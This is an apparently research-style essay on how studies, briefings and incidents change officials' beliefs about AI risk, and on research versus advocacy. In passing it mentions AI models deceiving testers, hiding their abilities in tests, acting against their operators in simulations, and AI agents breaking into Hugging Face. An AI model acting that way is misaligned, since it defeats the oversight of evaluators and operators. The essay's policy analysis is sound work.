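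The Institute for Government suggests that departments pick a few core questions from their lists each year as priorities. Doing this every year looks feasible, since Kemp and colleagues took less than four months from the invitations to the final workshop. Publication took another year and a half, by which time Covid-19 had killed tens of thousands of people in the UK, so organisers of an AI exercise should release the questions immediately. Researchers can also choose questions that are likely to matter after a minister leaves. Any government will want to know how often a test misses a dangerous capability, but the best response to last month's incident may no longer interest anyone by the time a study is finished.

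People who fund research or lobby for it can influence the list of research needs. Sarewitz and Pielke describe how groups campaigning on particular diseases influenced American medical research, sometimes to patients' great benefit. But most health research is done in rich countries and serves the needs of rich people. *Ten facts from critical and interpretive social sciences for environmental research* likewise finds that political discourse and funding choices often influence what researchers study.

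One question on DSIT's list is a mild example. The department's mission includes economic growth, and it asks "How can we ensure public attitudes to AI are positive". A study showing that the public is right to distrust a particular use of AI would be valuable but would not answer that question. AI companies could have a similar influence if they supplied many of the experts at a workshop.

Leaving the choice to scientists would not remove the problem, because they have interests too. Sarewitz and Pielke note that the case for scientific autonomy, if accepted, gives scientists control over public money. Both prefer the philosopher Philip Kitcher's ideal of "well-ordered science", in which research follows the priorities that representatives of all relevant viewpoints would choose after ideal deliberation. No workshop will achieve that, but organisers can make steering easier to detect. Kemp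 and colleagues published all 450 original questions, so anyone can look for important ones that the participants dropped.

A funder could also reserve part of the budget for questions that no official has asked. With £10 million a year, for example, it could spend £8 million on officials' questions and £2 million on ten studies of neglected hazards at £200,000 each. People who do not answer to the departments or companies concerned should choose these studies, because otherwise the same sponsors could steer the reserve as well.

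The reserve needs to include some money for telling officials what the studies find, because research that nobody requested can easily go unread. If a study reveals a real hazard and officials start asking about it, the £8 million can fund later work on it. There is no good evidence on how large the reserve should be, but the case for a large one is stronger when officials know little about the subject, because they will then ask about fewer of the hazards.

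## How officials change their minds when shown evidence

The official who moved from 2% to 7.5% after a positive study was following Bayes' rule, but real officials may not. A person who follows Bayes' rule combines her earlier belief with the new evidence and gives more weight to whichever is more certain.

Researchers can measure how officials respond to evidence by asking one for an estimate, showing her a study and asking again. Suppose she expects free school meals to raise enrolment by 2 percentage points, reads a study that found 6, and now expects 3. She has moved a quarter of the way to the result, so she gave the study a weight of 0.25. That is sensible if the study was small or she already knew the subject well. Researchers can detect departures from Bayes' rule by comparing many people. People might give more weight to welcome results than to unwelcome ones, or take little account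 of how precise the study was. The weight might also be below 0, if people move away from the result, or above 1, if they overshoot it.

### Development officials and good news

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville questioned 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21% were policymakers, typically programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers and aid agency staff. Senior officials often rely on briefings from people like these.

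Respondents considered imaginary school meals and cash transfer programmes in a place where 90% of children were already enrolled. They used sliders to spread probability over the possible effects on enrolment, saw two invented results, and then did it again. Vivalt and Coville chose at random whether the results included one 2 points above or 2 points below the person's own estimate. They also varied whether the results came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none. (A confidence interval is the range of values that fits the data reasonably well.)

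Before seeing any results, policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were more confident in their predictions, even though they said they knew less about such programmes. Officials who know little about a subject may therefore still not be open-minded about it.

People whose weights were between −0.5 and 1.5 gave good news more weight than bad news, by 0.17 on average. Among those with weights between 0 and 1, the only range consistent with Bayes' rule, the difference was 0.08 and not statistically significant. Only 55% of all weights were in that range, so many people either misunderstood the task or reasoned in some other way.

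Respondents also seemed to pay too little attention to the width of the confidence intervals, but only one of the three main tests of this was significant. Vivalt and Coville estimate that after seeing six typical studies, someone with both biases would expect an effect of 4.5 points, while a Bayesian would expect 4.1. That person's range of plausible effects would also be 31% too narrow. Vivalt and Coville warn against relying heavily on these figures. They found no significant difference in bias between policymakers and researchers, so the researchers who brief officials may well make the same mistakes.

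In another part of the experiment, 308 people divided a small fund of real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research. The average share for cash transfers was 36%, but people who saw wide confidence intervals for the transfers gave 8.4 percentage points less to them. They had therefore noticed the uncertainty and disliked it. An official who reads an uncertain study of AI could similarly become too confident in its estimate and still use the uncertainty as a reason not to spend money.

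### Brazilian mayors

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments with Brazilian municipalities. Mayors there have wide control over local policy and more power than most of Vivalt and Coville's respondents.

The first experiment involved 764 officials, about half of them mayors. They estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own municipality, and could then buy the result of a real study from Jamaica, Colombia or the United States. Each official had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the US. On average they offered 45 tickets, worth roughly $36, for the result, and 99% offered at least one. The researchers usually set the price at zero, so most officials received the result whatever they offered, and the experiment also shows how less interested officials reacted to it.

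On average, the officials gave the study a weight of about a third, but few of them behaved like the average.

| Weight given to the study | Share of officials |
|---|---|
| Below 0 (moved away from the result) | 15% |
| 0 (did not move) | 28% |
| Between 0 and 1 | 43% |
| Above 1 (overshot the result) | 13% |

Rounding explains some of the odd answers, because officials could report their beliefs only in steps of 0.1 standard deviations. An official whose belief moved from 0.46 to 0.54 would report 0.5 both times and appear not to have changed their mind.

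The officials gave larger studies more weight, but the difference was too small. The Colombian study had 11 times as many participants as the Jamaican one. Under simple assumptions, the weight officials gave the Colombian study relative to their earlier beliefs should also have been 11 times as high, but it was only 1.8 times as high.

Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials preferred good news, which seems to contradict Vivalt and Coville. But the larger studies they used found smaller effects, so bad news tended to come with better evidence. When they analysed large and small studies separately, officials gave good news about 0.1 more weight in both groups. Neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no bias, or a bias as large as the one Vivalt and Coville found. Officials may therefore have a modest preference for good news.

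The second experiment measured whether municipalities changed their policies. From 1,818 mayors attending a convention, Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 to invite to a 45-minute session on research about tax reminder letters. One of the studies presented, from Peru, found that simple letters raised tax compliance by 10%. Of the invited mayors, 38% came. When surveyors telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, 32% of those in the control group were using reminders. Attending the session raised the likelihood of using them by about 10 percentage points.

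The margin of error on that estimate is also about 10 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to 21 points. Because most invited mayors did not attend, the effect of an invitation was only about 4 points. Mayors who attended, and their tax officials, still had more accurate beliefs about the letters, which suggests that the information had spread within the municipal government. The experiment can't show that the evidence itself persuaded anyone, because a recommendation to send the letters might have worked just as well.

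### Telling a large effect from a small one

An official who believes a finding can still misjudge how much it matters. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, measured how much officials' valuations of programmes depended on the programmes' impact. The participants were 192 federal employees from 22 US agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*.

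The officials' valuations had an elasticity of 0.33 with respect to impact, so they valued a programme that does twice as much good only about 26% more. If they had valued programmes in proportion to impact, the elasticity would have been 1. Members of the public were even less sensitive, at 0.21. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* reports that officials' experience with evaluation was unrelated to their sensitivity.

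Toma and Bell then tried two decision aids. One showed programmes side by side, and the other combined several features of a programme's impact into a single figure. Together they raised the officials' elasticity by 0.20, to 0.53, so doubling a programme's impact raised the officials' valuation of it by about 44%.

Low sensitivity would matter a lot for catastrophic risk, where possible losses vary widely. One safeguard might save ten thousand lives and another ten million. If an elasticity of 0.33 held over that range, officials would value the second safeguard only about ten times as much as the first. It may not hold that far, but a researcher could still present both safeguards in one table rather than in separate reports.

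### What carries over to AI

These experiments all concern social and development programmes, whose results people can measure, such as how many children are in school a year later. Researchers can't count AI catastrophes in the same way, so they usually measure something else, such as how often a model deceives its testers. The official then has to judge what that implies about catastrophe. Even a very precise measurement may deserve little weight if the test doesn't resemble real use, because a confidence interval doesn't account for that difference.

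Neglect of precision probably generalizes. It appeared among Brazilian politicians and development staff, and Vivalt and Coville also found it in an experiment with online workers who had no particular connection to policy, so it looks like a general difficulty with statistics.

The mayors' adoption of reminder letters is a weaker guide because the letters were cheap, uncontroversial and likely to bring in money. Compulsory testing of AI models would impose costs on companies, and if no catastrophe followed, nobody could be sure that the tests had prevented one. The letters are more comparable to a small administrative step, such as a ministry asking for test results before it buys an AI model.

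Officials might change their beliefs about AI more than the mayors changed theirs about schooling, because officials who feel uninformed about AI, as many American local officials did, have good reason to be less certain. But the policymakers Vivalt and Coville studied were more certain than researchers despite knowing less, so a surveyor should ask officials how certain they are.

### A public talk at Harvard

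There is less evidence about AI risk itself. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a book event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

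About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but 61% of people chose the same range both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 chose a higher range.

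| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Bayes' rule predicts a pattern like this, because people who already know an argument have taken it into account. But newcomers might also be easier to persuade with a bad argument. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

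Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift. This measures how strongly the answers show that people tended to move upwards, not whether the talk gave them good reason to.

The main reason the result may not apply to officials is that the people surveyed had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. Before it began, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Afterwards 96% did, an increase of two or three people. Even those who knew little about the arguments started with estimates similar to everyone else's, so they were not typical newcomers. An official whose department sends her to a briefing may start out much more sceptical.

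There was also no control group. Some people may have given higher answers the second time because they felt social pressure after an hour with a persuasive speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and the result would be too high if those who disagreed were less likely to answer again. Kestin and Soares asked the second set of questions after the event and did not follow up later, whereas Hjort and colleagues did so with the mayors.

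Even if the effect was real, it might not change many decisions. A rise from 50.5% to 56.9% multiplies the odds by about 1.3. The same change in odds would move an official who started at 2% to only 2.6%.

### Familiarity and concern among AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 AI experts and found that worried experts tended to know more about AI safety than unworried ones, which might suggest that informing people makes them worry. The response rate was about 10%. Most respondents were academic researchers, and about 9% worked on AI safety.

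The survey asked respondents how well they knew terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. 63% had at most heard of it. The abstract says only 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The survey also asked about "scalable oversight", which means methods of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among respondents who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

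The relationship was often weaker than it looks from these percentages. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view.

The correlation also doesn't show that learning the terms raises concern, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about safety. People who work on AI safety know the vocabulary and are mostly worried, so they alone could produce some of the correlation. Most of these workers came from a single AI safety fellowship, which probably selected people who were already interested.

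In a better test, respondents to the same survey gave their views before and after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article on AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but the rise could have been due to chance, and the warnings did not clearly raise it more than the article did.

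Only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 for each, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. A few minutes' reading also gives people little information. But the test is better evidence of information's effect than the correlation is, and it gives little support to the survey's suggestion that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics also barely changed their views after long discussions with concerned experts.

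### Presenting a finding

Officials would probably understand the precision of a finding better from a sample size than from a confidence interval. In an experiment by Vivalt and Coville, 877 online workers could bid tokens for the results of studies that varied in precision. A Bayesian would have bid about 40 tokens for the most precise and 5 for the least. The workers bid 22 and 17 when they saw confidence intervals, and 26 and 15 when they saw the equivalent sample sizes. Many also misunderstood confidence intervals, bidding more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval that conveyed the same information.

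A tester could therefore write that a model hid its abilities in 12 of 200 tests, instead of giving a rate of 6% with an interval of 3% to 10%. The count is useful only if the tests were reasonably independent, because 200 slight variations on one question are closer to a single test.

The source of a finding may matter to officials as much as its content. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, asked policymakers to choose between programmes. The policymakers would accept a programme whose estimated effect on enrolment was 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it, or 6.4 points smaller if the evidence came from their own country. Most programmes have an effect of less than 5.4 points. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own, but did not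 prefer experiments to observational studies.

A British official might therefore trust a test by Britain's AI Security Institute more than the same test by an American company. Preferring local evidence makes more sense for schools, which differ between countries, than for a model's ability to help someone build a weapon, because the same model works much the same way everywhere. But officials have good reason to prefer a tester with no stake in the result.

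Repeating a message has diminishing returns. In work by Hjort and colleagues, officials gave the second study they saw 30% less weight than the first, which is reasonable, since they knew more by then. The order of studies becomes a problem when people ignore how precise each one is. Suppose an official's uncertainty has a variance (a measure of spread) of 4, and she sees a weak study with a variance of 12 followed by a strong one with a variance of 1. By Bayes' rule, she should give the strong study a weight of 0.75. If she mistook the weak study for a strong one, she would give the later study a weight of only 0.44. A researcher with a striking but weak result might do better to wait for the larger test than to use up officials' attention early.

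It also helps if officials have a reason to look for evidence. Research to Action's *Informing civil servants to make better decisions* (2019) describes a study in which Ethiopian officials made smaller errors in their beliefs when they had incentives to gather evidence before making decisions.

### Incidents and forecasts

None of these experiments compared an incident with a forecast, so any conclusion about which moves officials more is tentative. Several of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees expected governments to act only after a disaster. Incidents seem likelier to move sceptics, because an official can accept that AI agents broke into Hugging Face without accepting anyone's theory of AI, whereas believing a forecast of catastrophe requires trusting the forecaster's judgement. However, the shift in Congress in September 2026 followed a forecast by Jacob Coxon, although he had worked at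 Anthropic and his forecast came after a summer of incidents.

Officials who neglect sample size could read too much into a single incident or a year without one. A researcher presenting an incident could also report how many similar systems had run without trouble and describe the precautions the operators had taken.

An experiment could directly test how evidence changes officials' minds about AI risk, using a design adapted from *What policymakers want* (2026). In that study, policymakers compared pairs of programmes that varied in type of evidence, sample size and cost, and said which they would recommend for a pilot or for full implementation. For AI, half the officials could read about an incident and half could read a forecast, and each could then choose between a trial of compulsory testing, a law and no action.

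Groups that already brief lawmakers could also brief a randomly chosen half first, then survey everyone before briefing the rest. With 140 lawmakers, about as many as ControlAI has briefed, a difference of less than about 17 percentage points between the halves could easily be due to chance. Such a trial could detect a large effect on support for a policy, but would probably miss an effect the size of the Brazilian tax session's.

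## When changed beliefs do not reduce the risk

A study that could change an official's mind lowers the risk only if she hears of the finding, it moves her credence across her action threshold, she has the power to act, and the action works. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps gives the chance that the study lowers the risk. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps have happened |
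|---|---|
| The official hears of the finding | 0.4 |
| It moves her across her action threshold | 0.25 |
| She has the power to act | 0.3 |
| The action lowers the risk | 0.5 |

The result is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015, or 1.5%. Doubling any one of the four probabilities raises this to 3%, so a funder should fund whichever is cheapest to double. If £50,000 of briefings would raise the first from 0.4 to 0.8, and a £1 million follow-up study would raise the second from 0.25 to 0.5, the briefings would have the same effect for a twentieth of the cost. The follow-up study becomes more valuable once the briefings have succeeded, because it would then raise the result from 3% to 6%.

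The effect of increasing a probability by a fixed amount depends on the step. Adding 0.1 to the probability of the second step raises the result by 40%, while adding it to the last step raises the result by 20%. The last step, the probability that the action works, can also at most double because it cannot exceed 1.

### When the steps affect each other

The officials who hear of a finding today are probably the most interested. If those reached by extra briefings have only a 0.1 chance of crossing their threshold, doubling the audience raises the result from 1.5% to 2.1%, rather than doubling it to 3%. Success at one step can also make success at another more likely, as when an official who is more worried puts more effort into enforcing a rule.

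The multiplication fails badly when a majority has to agree. Suppose each member of a committee of nine has a 0.1 chance of hearing of the finding and being persuaded by it (0.4 × 0.25), independently of the others. If nobody supported the rule beforehand, the chance of winning five votes is about 0.09%. Doubling each member's chance to 0.2 raises it to about 2%, 22 times as high. But if four members already supported the rule, the chance of winning a fifth vote would be 41%, and doubling each remaining member's chance would raise it only to 67%. Briefings that seem useless at the start of a campaign can therefore help a lot later, when more members support the rule.

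An action can also increase the risk. If a rule has a 0.5 chance of lowering the risk and a 0.2 chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit is the same as that of a harmless rule with a 0.3 chance of working. If those two chances were reversed, persuading more officials to support the rule would, on average, increase the risk.

### Short terms of office

If a quarter of officials change jobs every year, only 42% of those a study persuades will still be in post after three years. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French think tank CeSIA, writes in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that nobody prioritises a problem they expect to arrive after they have left office. American representatives elected in November 2026 serve until January 2029. One who accepted the IST respondents' median date of 2032 for AGI-like systems could reasonably expect a successor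 to have to deal with them.

Whole governments lose interest too. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* contrasts the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 with the Paris AI Action Summit two summits later, in early 2025, where US Vice President JD Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety. Transformer suggests changes of government, other urgent priorities and a stronger sense of competition as possible reasons. According to Lawfare, safety concerns also grew in the G7 group of rich democracies, then gave way to talk of prosperity.

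Researchers can partly protect their work against this by aiming for laws, which outlast the people who pass them, rather than executive orders, which a new president can cancel. Segerie also advises explaining the danger behind any measure they recommend, because successors who don't know the reason for it can't defend it when it becomes inconvenient.

### Rivalry between companies and states

The threshold formula shows why someone who believes in the danger may still not act alone. Suppose a pause in development would cost a company $1 billion, and the catastrophe would cost $40 billion. If every company paused, the risk would fall by half, so the chief executive's threshold would be 1 / (0.5 × 40), or 5%. If only her company paused, its rivals would continue and the risk might fall by just 5%, so her threshold would be 1 / (0.05 × 40), or 50%.

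A chief executive with a credence of 33% would therefore join a general pause but not begin one. More evidence of danger would not change her decision unless it raised her credence above 50%. A reliable way to check that rivals had paused might change it, since it would make a general pause possible. The same reasoning applies to governments. Segerie notes that *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, depends on the United States and China reaching an agreement by 2029.

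### Authority and enforcement

Most persuaded legislators can do little alone. A commenter on Segerie's essay points out that an American law needs the support of 218 representatives, 51 senators and the president, or 290 representatives and 67 senators to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 senators to end debate. If every member in Amram's November count voted for the same bill, it would still be 98 votes short of passing the House and 18 short of ending debate in the Senate.

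Decision-makers can also fail to use the authority they have. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders to avoid supplying someone who wants to make a pathogen. Segerie describes mandatory screening as a reasonable and fairly cheap measure that people have advocated for years. The US government's AI Action Plan mentions screening, but no law required it when he wrote in July 2026. The government had already accepted that the danger existed, so another study of it would probably have added little.

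After a law passes, regulators still have to enforce it. Segerie fears that the EU's AI law could produce no meaningful penalties even when companies plainly break it, as he thinks has happened with the EU's social media rules. He allows that regulators have reasons for caution, since a penalty can turn a company against them when a request for information might have been enough. But a company that cares only about money will compare the cost of complying with the penalty it expects. If a safety test costs €20 million and skipping it carries a 5% chance of a €100 million fine, skipping it saves the company €15 million on average.

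### The comparison with climate change

Climate policy shows that officials can accept a risk for decades without acting decisively. Nathan and Hyams sorted obstacles into individual, organisational and societal levels, which they took from research by Rickards and colleagues on senior decision-makers and climate change. A briefing works mainly at the individual level, by changing what one person believes. It does not change the incentives in that person's organisation or the economic competition at the societal level.

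The climate movement also had far more people to apply pressure. By Segerie's figures, 3,907 non-governmental organisations had observer status at the UN climate talks by 2025, while about 45 organisations with some 500 staff worked on the non-technical side of AI safety. He takes the gap as a reason to expand AI advocacy. But global carbon dioxide emissions were still rising in 2024, which suggests that even a much bigger AI advocacy movement might fall short.

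Restricting the most powerful AI models could be easier than limiting climate change. Only a few companies train those models, so a regulator would have far fewer people to deal with, whereas cutting emissions means changing how billions of people travel, heat their homes and eat. But action on AI could be harder to justify, because climate scientists can point to a century of rising temperatures, while an official worried about losing control of AI has to defend large costs mostly with evidence about systems that don't exist yet.

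Some people who expect very powerful AI also have principled reasons for not acting. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told 80,000 Hours that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years was over 80%, maybe 90%. According to Segerie, Ball still prefers light regulation because he thinks that hasty rules would lock in bad policy and that the US government is incompetent and self-serving. Segerie attributes their disagreement mainly to Ball's lower estimate of the probability of catastrophe. If so, more evidence about timing would not change Ball's position, and evidence about how well governments regulate new technologies might matter as much as evidence about the danger.

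### What officials think voters want

An official who is convinced of a danger may do nothing because she believes, perhaps wrongly, that her voters would object. In *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2017) used 3,765 surveys of American politicians from 2012 and 2014. They asked state legislators and candidates what share of people in their district held a given view, then compared the answers with estimates from a large national survey.

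Politicians of both parties overestimated their constituents' support for conservative positions, by more than 20 percentage points on issues such as gun control. Republicans made larger errors than Democrats. In districts where most people favoured same-sex marriage, Republican politicians thought on average that their constituents opposed it by three to one. The errors persisted in very competitive districts, where misjudging voters should hurt politicians most. Politicians knew which districts were more conservative than others, but thought nearly all of them were further right than they were.

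Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians were generalising from the people who contacted them. In 2008 Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their representative in the US House, and they were especially likely to contact fellow Republicans. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers did not vary who contacted whom. But they cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents, or a single poll of the district, changed how legislators voted.

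The direction of the error may differ for AI. In an interview published by the Niskanen Center, a researcher described a large "false consensus effect", in which elites believe the public agrees with them. The interviewer noted that this study gave less support for the idea of a general conservative bias. If the effect holds for AI, an official who is unworried will tend to assume that her voters are unworried too. Persuading her of the danger might then also change what she thinks voters want, so progress on one step of the chain would help with another.

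Polls suggest that politicians who expect voters to oppose AI regulation are mistaken. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. A surveyor could ask legislators to guess these percentages for their own districts and then poll those districts, as Broockman and Skovron did for other issues. IST's stated aims for its survey did not include asking such a question.

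A legislator who knew the poll results might still decide that regulating AI would win her few votes, because voters can favour a rule without punishing a politician who ignores it. Segerie reports that only about 1% of Americans named AI when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem. Researchers surveying officials should therefore ask separately what they think voters want and how many votes they think depend on the issue.

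Politicians may fear the AI industry's money more than they fear their voters. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, says that high-profile industry spending has led some candidates to avoid commenting on AI. One commenter on Segerie's essay disagrees, citing Alex Bores, who sponsored a New York AI safety law and ran for Congress. The industry attacked Bores openly, and he lost by about 4 points. The commenter says people had expected him to lose by 10 to 15, and takes the smaller margin as evidence that the attacks backfired. Even so, his loss might discourage other candidates from speaking up.

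### The case for advocacy over research

Segerie's essay, published on 11 July 2026, makes the strongest claim about how much officials' beliefs matter. He argues that researchers have already identified good safety measures, but that companies and governments are not applying them, mainly because the people in charge do not believe in the danger. He concludes that additional effort now does more good in advocacy than in research. He describes four levels that a policymaker has to pass through.

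| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0 | Knows that serious people think there is a big problem |
| 1 | Is convinced that AI poses an existential risk |
| 2 | Actively pushes for safety |
| 3 | Pushes for safety even alone or at some cost |

A commenter proposed an eight-level scale, which Segerie welcomed. It separates people who are privately concerned from those who have said so publicly. This would help anyone comparing surveys with public statements, since only a confidential survey can identify people who keep their concern private. Neither scale measures authority, so a champion with no power ranks above a minister who is merely convinced.

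Segerie says he has "skin in this game" because he runs a think tank that does this kind of advocacy. He also says he wrote quickly and expects some of his claims not to hold up. Several of his figures are his own or other people's estimates.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk | His estimate |
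| At least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums are below level 0 | His rough estimate |
| About three members of Congress are at level 3 | His count |
| US AI governance has 3.6 researchers for every advocate | Estimate by Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, which advocated regulation |
| Of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society | Count by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying |

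The argument depends mostly on the first claim, which is also the hardest to check. Segerie does not list the people he means. His experience comes mostly from European and international institutions, and he acknowledges knowing less about the United States. A surveyor could test the claim fairly cheaply by asking a sample of ministers' advisers whether they had ever discussed an AI catastrophe for half an hour, and with whom.

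Even if the claim is true, the lack of such a conversation may not be why these policymakers are unworried. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics talked at length with concerned experts and barely changed their views. Segerie himself cites a study by Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted voters' attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He infers that one meeting with a minister's chief of staff will achieve almost nothing, and that officials need to hear the same message several times from independent people.

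Repeating the message would not take many people. He estimates that the field has 500 non-technical staff and that about a fifth of them, or 100 people, do advocacy. Meeting each of 1,000 policymakers four times would take 40 meetings per advocate, less than one a week for a year. The difficulty is getting the meetings, and the Commission figures suggest that industry gets most of them.

ControlAI's work offers some evidence that meetings with lawmakers produce support. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reports that ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and that 112 had supported its campaign on extinction risk and binding regulation. The count is ControlAI's own and has no comparison group, and lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more receptive than those who refuse. Lawmakers also risk less by adding their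 names to a campaign than by defying a party leader in a vote. If all 112 sat in the House of Commons, they would make up 17% of it.

Events since July only partly fit the argument. Segerie expected that no warning would be clear enough to convince most decision-makers in time, and recalled ministerial staff asking him whether the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model were just hype. Two months later, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days of Jacob Coxon's post. That was faster than his account suggests, but the leaders who control legislation hardly moved, as he might have predicted.

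### Replies to the essay

Several readers doubted that existing safety measures are good enough. Segerie cites ratings of companies' risk management by the organisation SaferAI, in which Anthropic scored highest, at 35%. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would score 59%. This gap supports his view that companies neglect known measures. But no company does what the remaining 41 points require, and some of it may need new research.

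One commenter expected future systems to keep learning after release, which could make many current tests useless. Segerie agreed that this would probably break a good part of them, but replied that his claim concerned the risk from current and near-term systems, and that people would discover that today's measures no longer work by applying them. His second point supports requiring testing, but gives little support for writing particular tests into a law that takes years to amend.

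Segerie's essay says that a strong international agreement would cut the probability of AI takeover from about 45% to 7%. Those numbers came from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who later commented that he now expected a significantly smaller reduction. Segerie then added a note with Greenblatt's newer figure of about 19%. All these figures are one researcher's judgement. Taken at face value, the revised figures mean that political will could remove more than half of the risk, but that a chance of takeover of about 19% would remain even with a strong agreement.

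Advocacy can also provoke a backlash. Leicht warns that if political money for AI safety flows too narrowly and visibly, it will galvanise opponents and could ruin the whole issue politically. Segerie's essay discusses Richard Ngo's related worry that raising awareness without concrete proposals can lead people to join the race, as happened when concern about AI helped to create OpenAI. Segerie answers that advocates now have concrete proposals, and that AI policy is already partisan and flawed. Having concrete proposals is a reasonable reply to Ngo, but the point about partisanship does not answer Leicht, because a partisan issue can become more partisan. Amram's total of 162 members would be much less useful if they all belonged to one party.

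Advocates also need research to know what to say. A professional policy advocate described a randomised trial by Social Change Lab that tested how reading about eleven different harms affected about 3,500 participants' willingness to act. Job loss was the harm people raised first on their own, but reading about it was among the least effective at getting them to act. Extinction resonated least, but reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. The participants do not appear to have been officials, so the trial is a better guide to public campaigns than to meetings with ministers.

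Segerie largely accepts this point. He wants more research on what moves a cabinet adviser from worrying about cyberattacks to worrying about loss of control. He also says all his presentations to policymakers use one technical paper, on AI models that act against their operators in simulated companies. Without research like that, he would have less to show them.

His argument is therefore strongest against governance papers that no official has asked for and nobody plans to present. Green-Lowe estimated that US AI governance had about 203 full-time researchers and 56 advocates. Segerie suggests two ratios, and the more modest one, equal numbers, would mean moving about 73 posts from research to advocacy. Some of those researchers would make poor advocates, and the first few moves would probably do more good than the last few. A funder could start with researchers who already know officials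 and want to spend more time with them.

### How much research aimed at officials can achieve

Suppose every official in the invented example heard of the finding and crossed her threshold. The first two probabilities would then be 1, and the chance of lowering the risk would be 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. That is ten times the original 1.5%, but more persuasion could not raise it further. Raising it would require giving the officials more power or finding them a more effective action.

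Research can expand what officials are able to do and improve the results. A way to verify that rivals have paused gives a government a new option, and a more reliable test makes a testing law more likely to work. Legal research might show that a ministry already has a power its staff think it lacks. A funder who asked officials only how worried they are would miss these opportunities, so a survey should also ask what they have the authority to do and what they expect would happen if they did it.

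Technical fixes that companies adopt out of self-interest can lower the risk without persuading any official. If a project has a 10% chance of finding a cheap way to make AI models more reliable, and companies would adopt it 60% of the time, the project has a 6% chance of lowering the risk. But companies have their own reasons to look for methods that customers will pay for, so a charitable funder may only bring the discovery forward by a few months. More reliable models may also encourage people to use AI in more dangerous settings.

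Such a funder's best opportunities may be methods that already exist but are a nuisance to install. Segerie gives the example of constitutional classifiers, filters that stop a model from answering dangerous requests. More than a year after the original paper, he could find no ready-made version, so each company's safety team had to build its own, and at smaller companies that team may have only a handful of people. He proposes a shared library that Chinese companies or the French company Mistral could adopt easily. Each company would still have to decide to use it, but adopting it would take so little work that even a manager who puts the risk at 0.1% might agree. Before paying for the library, a funder could ask the safety staff at a few of these companies whether they would install it.
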